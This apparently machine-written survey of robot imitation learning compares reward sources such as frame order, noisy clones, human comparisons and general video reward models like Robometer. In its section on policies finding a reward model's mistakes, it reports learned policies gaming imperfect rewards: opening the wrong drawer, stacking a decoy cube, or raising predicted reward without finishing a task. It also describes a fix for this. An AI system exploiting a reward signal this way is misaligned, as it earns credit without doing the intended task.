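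| Task | Following the expert's recorded hand motion | CIMER |
|---|---|---|
| Hammering a nail | 28.0% | 92.7% |
| Moving an object | 34.5% | 96.0% |
| Opening a door | 10.5% | 76.3% |

Replaying the expert's hand positions usually failed, because positions do not show how hard to grip or push. Practice made up for much of this missing information. Rewarding only the hand's motion brought little or no improvement, so the recorded movement of the object was essential.

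CIMER starts with a rough guess at the expert's actions, which a learner from observations may not have. Its actions are target positions for the joints, and a separate controller supplies the forces, so the recorded positions approximate the actions. Training begins by cloning that guess, so CIMER has to correct an approximate motion instead of finding one from scratch. CIMER also has far more expert data than a learner with a single recording.

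*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct reason to doubt that rankings are necessary. Its learner had 50 action-free recordings of the Adroit door task. It used soft actor-critic, as the ranking game does, but no rankings or novelty bonus. The main change was in the discriminator.

Their method, DIFO, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The model sees the current state and a noisy version of the next one, and tries to predict the noise. It does this once with a label that says "expert" and once with a label that says "learner". If $L_E$ and $L_A$ are the errors with the two labels, the discriminator's output is

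$$D(s,s')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(L_A-L_E)}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets its sensitivity. Here, unlike in GAIfO, a high value means that the transition looks like the expert's. If $L_A-L_E$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 10, then $D$ is about 0.88.

DIFO learned to open the door over ten million steps of practice, faster than the other methods Huang and colleagues tested, including BCO and GAIfO. Another method without rankings, based on optimal transport, also learned the task. Optimal transport measures how far the states in one trajectory would have to move to match those in another.

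A simple test with one-dimensional states suggests why DIFO worked. GAIfO's reward fell abruptly outside the expert's transitions, while DIFO's fell more smoothly and could guide a learner that was still far from the expert. A good ranking provides the same kind of guidance, but DIFO got it from the expert's recordings and the learner's own attempts, without access to an agent that had already solved the task.

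The door result also depends on details of the training. When Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model to reproduce both the learner's transitions and the expert's, success on the door fell to 0%. The expert data were the same, so a lack of information in the observations cannot explain this failure. The six rival methods in the ranking-game experiment may have failed for similar reasons.

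*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) also found that rewarding more states helped. Its method rewarded the learner for reaching states from which a single action could lead to a state in the expert's record. With one demonstration, the learner matched the expert on the Adroit door task. The demonstration included actions, so this is not learning from observations, but the result supports the view that rewarding too few states is a large part of the difficulty.

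It is therefore no longer right to call door-opening unsolvable from expert observations alone. It is still uncertain whether the robosuite door is solvable with the data that Sikchi and colleagues used, because the later studies changed the simulation and the amount of expert data. None of the three later studies tested the pen task, where the ranking game's success remains the stronger evidence for rankings.

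## Can useful rankings be had without a solved task or many human labels?

In the door and pen tests, the rankings came from an agent that had already learnt the tasks with the true reward. Researchers have also looked for rankings that take less work to get, using the order of frames in a video, noisy copies of the expert, quick human judgements during training, and models that score videos of robots.

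### Later frames count as better

In a video of someone opening a drawer, the drawer is usually further open in the later frames. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, turn this into a free ranking. Of any two frames from the same successful video, the later one counts as better. A video of 100 frames gives 4,950 such pairs, and nobody has to label them. (T-REX's time-based labels compared whole attempts by an improving learner, not frames within one attempt.)

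A network gives each frame $s$ a score $u(s)$. For every pair in which $s_i$ comes later than $s_j$, training tries to increase

$$\log\frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)}+e^{u(s_j)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to single frames. If the starting frame has a score of 0, the probability that another frame is further along than the start is

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(s)}}.$$

A frame with a score of 2 therefore has a $p$ of 0.88.

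The network trains only on frames from successful videos, so its scores for other states can be badly wrong. In a simulated maze with two walls, it gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had entered, and a learner that always moved towards higher scores would not necessarily have reached the goal. Rank2Reward therefore adds a discriminator $D$, which here is close to 1 for states that look like the expert's. The reward is

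$$r(s)=\log p(s)+\alpha\big[\log D(s)-\log(1-D(s))\big].$$

If the discriminator is perfect, the part in square brackets equals $\log\big(d^E(s)/d^\pi(s)\big)$. Its average over the learner's states is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's visitation and the expert's. The learner therefore maximises progress minus a penalty, scaled by $\alpha$, for straying from the expert.

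With $\alpha=1$, a state that the expert visits a hundredth as often as the learner incurs a penalty of 4.6, while the progress term rises only from −0.69 at the start to almost 0 at the end. The discriminator therefore determines nearly all of the reward far from the expert's path, and the ranking mostly helps the learner move forward once it is on the path.

Rank2Reward needs neither expert actions nor human labels. Yang and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm that learned from camera images, with less than two hours of practice per task. They compared it with a version of GAIL whose discriminator took only states as input.

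| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle | steps of practice | 4,391 | failed |
| Opening a drawer | steps of practice | 6,079 | failed |
| Sweeping | objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | steps of practice | 79 | failed |

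This version of GAIL used $D$ itself as the reward, so the two methods differ in the scale of the reward as well as in the ranking. The simulated tests include a fairer comparison with AIRL, whose reward is exactly the part in square brackets. Adding the ranking clearly helped on four of eight tasks, including hammering and opening a drawer, and made little difference on the others. ROT, which uses optimal transport and no rankings, did noticeably better than Rank2Reward at pushing and at opening a door.

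The ranking makes sense only if the expert gets steadily closer to success. Yang and colleagues derive this steady progress from the assumption that every state has a positive reward, but positive rewards don't guarantee it. For example, if the expert earns 10 in its first state and 1 in every later state, its expected future reward falls after the first step.

The ranking fails on tasks that repeat. Suppose the rabbit runs ten laps of the grid, from A to B to D to C and back to A. Of the 100 ways to pair a visit to A with a visit to B, B comes later in 55 and A in 45, so the two cells get nearly the same score. C, the last cell of each lap, scores slightly higher than the others, and a learner that followed this ranking alone would stop there instead of running laps.

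Stepping back causes a different failure. Imagine a robot that starts at a locked door, fetches a key from a drawer, returns to the door and goes through to the corridor:

$$\text{door},\quad \text{drawer},\quad \text{door},\quad \text{corridor}.$$

The drawer comes after one visit to the door and before the other, so the two places rank equally. The learner gets no extra progress reward for going to the drawer, although it cannot succeed without going there. The problem disappears if the state includes whether the robot is holding the key, because the two visits to the door are then different states, but a camera image may not show whether the robot has the key.

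Like interpolated rankings, frame order leaves failures unranked. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) argues that rewards based on overall progress have a related limit, because they can miss small mistakes in how a robot carries out a movement. It addresses this by learning from recordings in which the robot makes a mistake and tries again.

### Spoiling a copy of the expert

A learner can also manufacture bad attempts. Brown and colleagues do this in D-REX, short for Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation:

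1. They clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. They run the clone many times, replacing its chosen action with a random one with probability $\epsilon$.
3. They rank attempts with a lower $\epsilon$ above attempts with a higher one.
4. They fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX and train a new policy on it.

More noise should mean more mistakes. If the clone picks the right action with probability $\beta$ and there are many possible actions, an attempt of $T$ steps contains about

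$$T\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big)$$

wrong actions. For a clone that is right 80% of the time, that is 20 mistakes in 100 steps without noise, 60 when half the actions are random, and 100 when all of them are. This calculation treats the steps as independent. In reality one bad action can ruin everything that follows, which usually widens the gap between low and high noise.

On HalfCheetah, Brown and colleagues started with one poor demonstration, which had a return of 188, and made 100 attempts at 20 noise levels. The policy cloned from the demonstration scored only −116, but the policy trained on the fitted reward reached 973. Taking the best of three training runs, D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. It failed at Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. On Hopper it averaged 2,072, less than GAIL's 2,700.

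D-REX needs the expert's actions for its first step, so as it stands it can't learn from observations alone. Brown and colleagues suggest cloning from observations instead, with a method such as BCO. The HalfCheetah result makes this more plausible, because the clone was poor but its noisy attempts were still useful. But the clone has to do something relevant to the task. If every attempt to open a door misses the handle, ranking the attempts by noise mainly teaches the learner that smooth movement is better than jerky movement.

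*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that D-REX has a weakness in more complex domains, where performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. For example, a gripper jammed against a handle might come free if it shook a little.

### Asking people where to look next

People can compare attempts that appear in no video, including the learner's own failures, but this takes time. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) counted how many labels their learners needed and found a way to use them that tolerates labelling mistakes. In their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), human comparisons determine where the learner explores but do not supply the reward that the policy maximises.

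1. A person looks at two states the learner has reached and clicks on the one closer to the goal.
2. Training fits a closeness score $f(s)$ to these clicks, using the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The learner chooses a state to return to from those it has already reached, with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha f(s)}$.
4. It uses its current policy to go there, then acts at random for a while and stores what happens.
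5. It trains its policy on the stored transitions and starts again.

The policy takes the current state and a target state as input. Training can use any state the learner reached later in an attempt as the target, and treats the action it took as the right answer. If a rabbit goes east from A to B and then north to D, it learns that going east from A can lead to D, and so can going north from B. The learner has in effect made its own demonstrations with actions included, and these are correct even if the person clicked on the wrong state.

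A wrong click therefore slows the learner down. Suppose three reached states have closeness scores of 0, 1 and 2, and $\alpha=1$. The learner returns to them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If wrong clicks swap the scores of the best two, it returns to the most promising state only 24% of the time, and needs about 2.7 times as many attempts to explore from that state as often as it would have with the correct scores. A learner that used the same scores as a reward could settle in the wrong state permanently.

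Torne and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call the resulting policies optimal, since a rabbit that took a detour to D will also learn the detour. Their tests still show a large benefit. This table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of training, using labels supplied by a program. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | Same policy training, no comparisons | Reward fitted to comparisons | Hand-written reward |
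|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The last two columns use the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In the maze, the algorithm succeeded with the hand-written reward and failed with the reward fitted to comparisons, so the fitted reward seems to have caused the failure. In block stacking, it failed with both rewards, even though the program that labelled HuGE's comparisons used the hand-written one. HuGE did better there because of how it explored and trained.

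This is closer to a direct test of rankings as a guide to exploration than anything in the door and pen experiments. But the learner in the column without comparisons is a weak baseline, because it never deliberately returns to a promising state. In the four rooms, Torne and colleagues also tried a learner that returned to rarely visited states without human guidance. It finished at an average distance of 0.13, much better than 1.15 but less reliable than HuGE.

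For the kitchen task, in which a simulated arm opens a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, 109 volunteers also gave a total of 2,678 labels. The learner did better with these than with the program's labels. Thirty labels took a volunteer less than two minutes on average, so the whole set took under three hours of work. The learner did less well in a repeat with four people, but they gave far fewer labels (1,670), so we can't tell whether the variety of people mattered.

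The number of labels needed depends on how often the software requests them. In the four rooms, frequent requests used more labels but reduced the amount of practice needed. Five comparisons at a time worked about as well as 20 or 100, but one was too few. Fitting a closeness score needed 40 to 59% fewer labels than an older method in which people directly chose the state to return to, because the score also applies to states nobody has labelled.

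On a real robot, about 130 labels were enough for a pick-and-place task and 150 for drawing the letter U. The robot practised for at least 20 hours on the first task and six on the second. Both policies began with five imperfect demonstrations that included actions, so these results don't show how many labels a learner would need if it started from scratch. HuGE itself needs a goal state instead of an expert video. The last frame of the expert's record might serve as the goal for opening a door, but running has no final state to aim for.

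Human corrections can also produce comparisons. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a person sees where the agent is about to go and can take over. If they do, their action counts as better than the agent's in the current state and in several predicted future ones. One correction therefore yields many comparisons, but the person has to supply the right action, which a learner from observations doesn't have.

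### Models that judge robot videos

A general model that can judge any robot video would spare people from labelling each new task. Finding enough failures to train it on is hard, because most robot data sets contain successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turn successes into failures by keeping a video but changing the instruction, so that a robot placing a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short. With some real failures added, they had 45,072 training examples, each scored from 1 to 5.

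Training on the invented failures cut the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 1.45 points to 0.85 on a test set that people had checked. Lee and colleagues then used the larger model's scores to improve a real robot's policy. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards, success on the two tasks reached 75% and 90%. With scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, it reached only 10% and 45%.

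*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses actual rankings and far more data. Its dataset has over a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot, including many failed attempts. The model learns to estimate progress within successful videos and to predict which of two videos shows a task done better. The labels for these pairs come mostly from existing information. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one at the same task, a video of the right task above a video of another task, and a normal video above one that software has partly rewound.

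Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new trajectories, using Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well it ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 and the smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50. If there were no ties, they put 82% and 75% of pairs in the right order, respectively. Liang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed.

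| What the model learned from | Agreement with frame order in successful videos | Ranking of good and bad attempts ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The top row is strong evidence of the limits of frame order. A model can track progress in successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. Adding comparisons helped, even without real failures, and adding real failures helped further. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) also uses robot failures, with detailed annotations, to train a reward model.

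Robometer also made learning faster in one experiment. Liang and colleagues trained a version of it on simulated tasks, then used it to reward learners that started from scratch on two tasks that weren't in its training data. They learned two to four times faster than learners rewarded only for success. This supports the claim that rankings reduce exploration, and nobody had to solve the new tasks first. But Liang and colleagues chose tasks that the learners rewarded only for success could also master eventually, so the result doesn't show that rankings can rescue a search that would otherwise fail.

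On a real arm, Robometer's rewards raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. The starting policy had already learned from a large set of demonstrations with actions. Practice mostly improved how the robot chose among things it could already do.

### When the policy finds the model's mistakes

A learner that trains on a model's scores will also learn whatever the model wrongly rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model given no demonstrations often judged an assembly task finished when it wasn't. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the learner never completed the task.

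That failure is easy to notice, but in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report one that a rising success rate can hide. They asked a robot to open the middle drawer of three and used Robometer's scores to improve its policy. The robot opened the middle drawer more often, but it also opened a wrong one more often. The table gives the rates in simulation and on a real robot running the policies trained in simulation.

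| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

RoboReward's scores caused the same problem. On average, Robometer had ranked the outcomes correctly, giving 0.64 to the correct drawer and 0.61 to the wrong one. But both scores were well above the average of 0.32 over all attempts, which was low because most attempts achieved very little.

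Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from where it started, an attempt $\tau$ with reward $r(\tau)$ ends up with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its starting probability and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the penalty. With the average scores above and $\beta=0.5$, the right drawer goes from 17% to about 30% and the wrong drawer from 14% to about 23%. Both grow at the expense of attempts that do nothing useful.

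This is a problem for using rankings to guide exploration. Giving a near miss more reward than a complete failure helps a learner that hasn't yet succeeded, but it also rewards opening the wrong drawer. In a task of stacking a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in one arrangement of the cubes. Luo and colleagues had predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong.

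Their prediction needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy. Someone labels the outcomes and checks whether wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting place, renders the images again and rescores them with Robometer. Moving the wrong drawer then adds nothing to the score. Training with these scores left the wrong-drawer rate at about 16%, almost the same as with the true reward.

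The ranking game's live ranking might also lower the reward for opening the wrong drawer, but none of these studies combined it with a general reward model.

### Cost, coverage and risk

| Source of rankings | What someone must supply | Bad behaviour it covers | Main way it misleads the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame order (Rank2Reward) | successful videos | none | treats necessary steps back as lost progress |
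| Added noise (D-REX) | expert actions, or a usable clone made without them | the clone's random mistakes | can reward smooth movement instead of success |
| Live comparisons (HuGE) | a goal state and 130 to 2,800 labels per task | states the learner reaches | sends it to explore in the wrong places |
| General reward model (Robometer) | a million trajectories once, then an instruction for each task | failures by many robots at many tasks | rewards failures that look like success |

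For the robosuite door, frame order would be the easiest ranking to try, since the expert's recording already contains it. It would help most after the hand had reached the handle, but the learner may well get stuck before then. D-REX would need a clone that sometimes touched the door, and in Sikchi and colleagues' experiments, BCO did not produce one that could solve the task.

HuGE and a general reward model could both compare the early, clumsy attempts. Based on the HuGE kitchen experiment, a few hours of human comparisons might be enough for the door task. A general model wouldn't need those comparisons, but someone should first check how it scores a hand that pulls firmly on the wrong part of the door.
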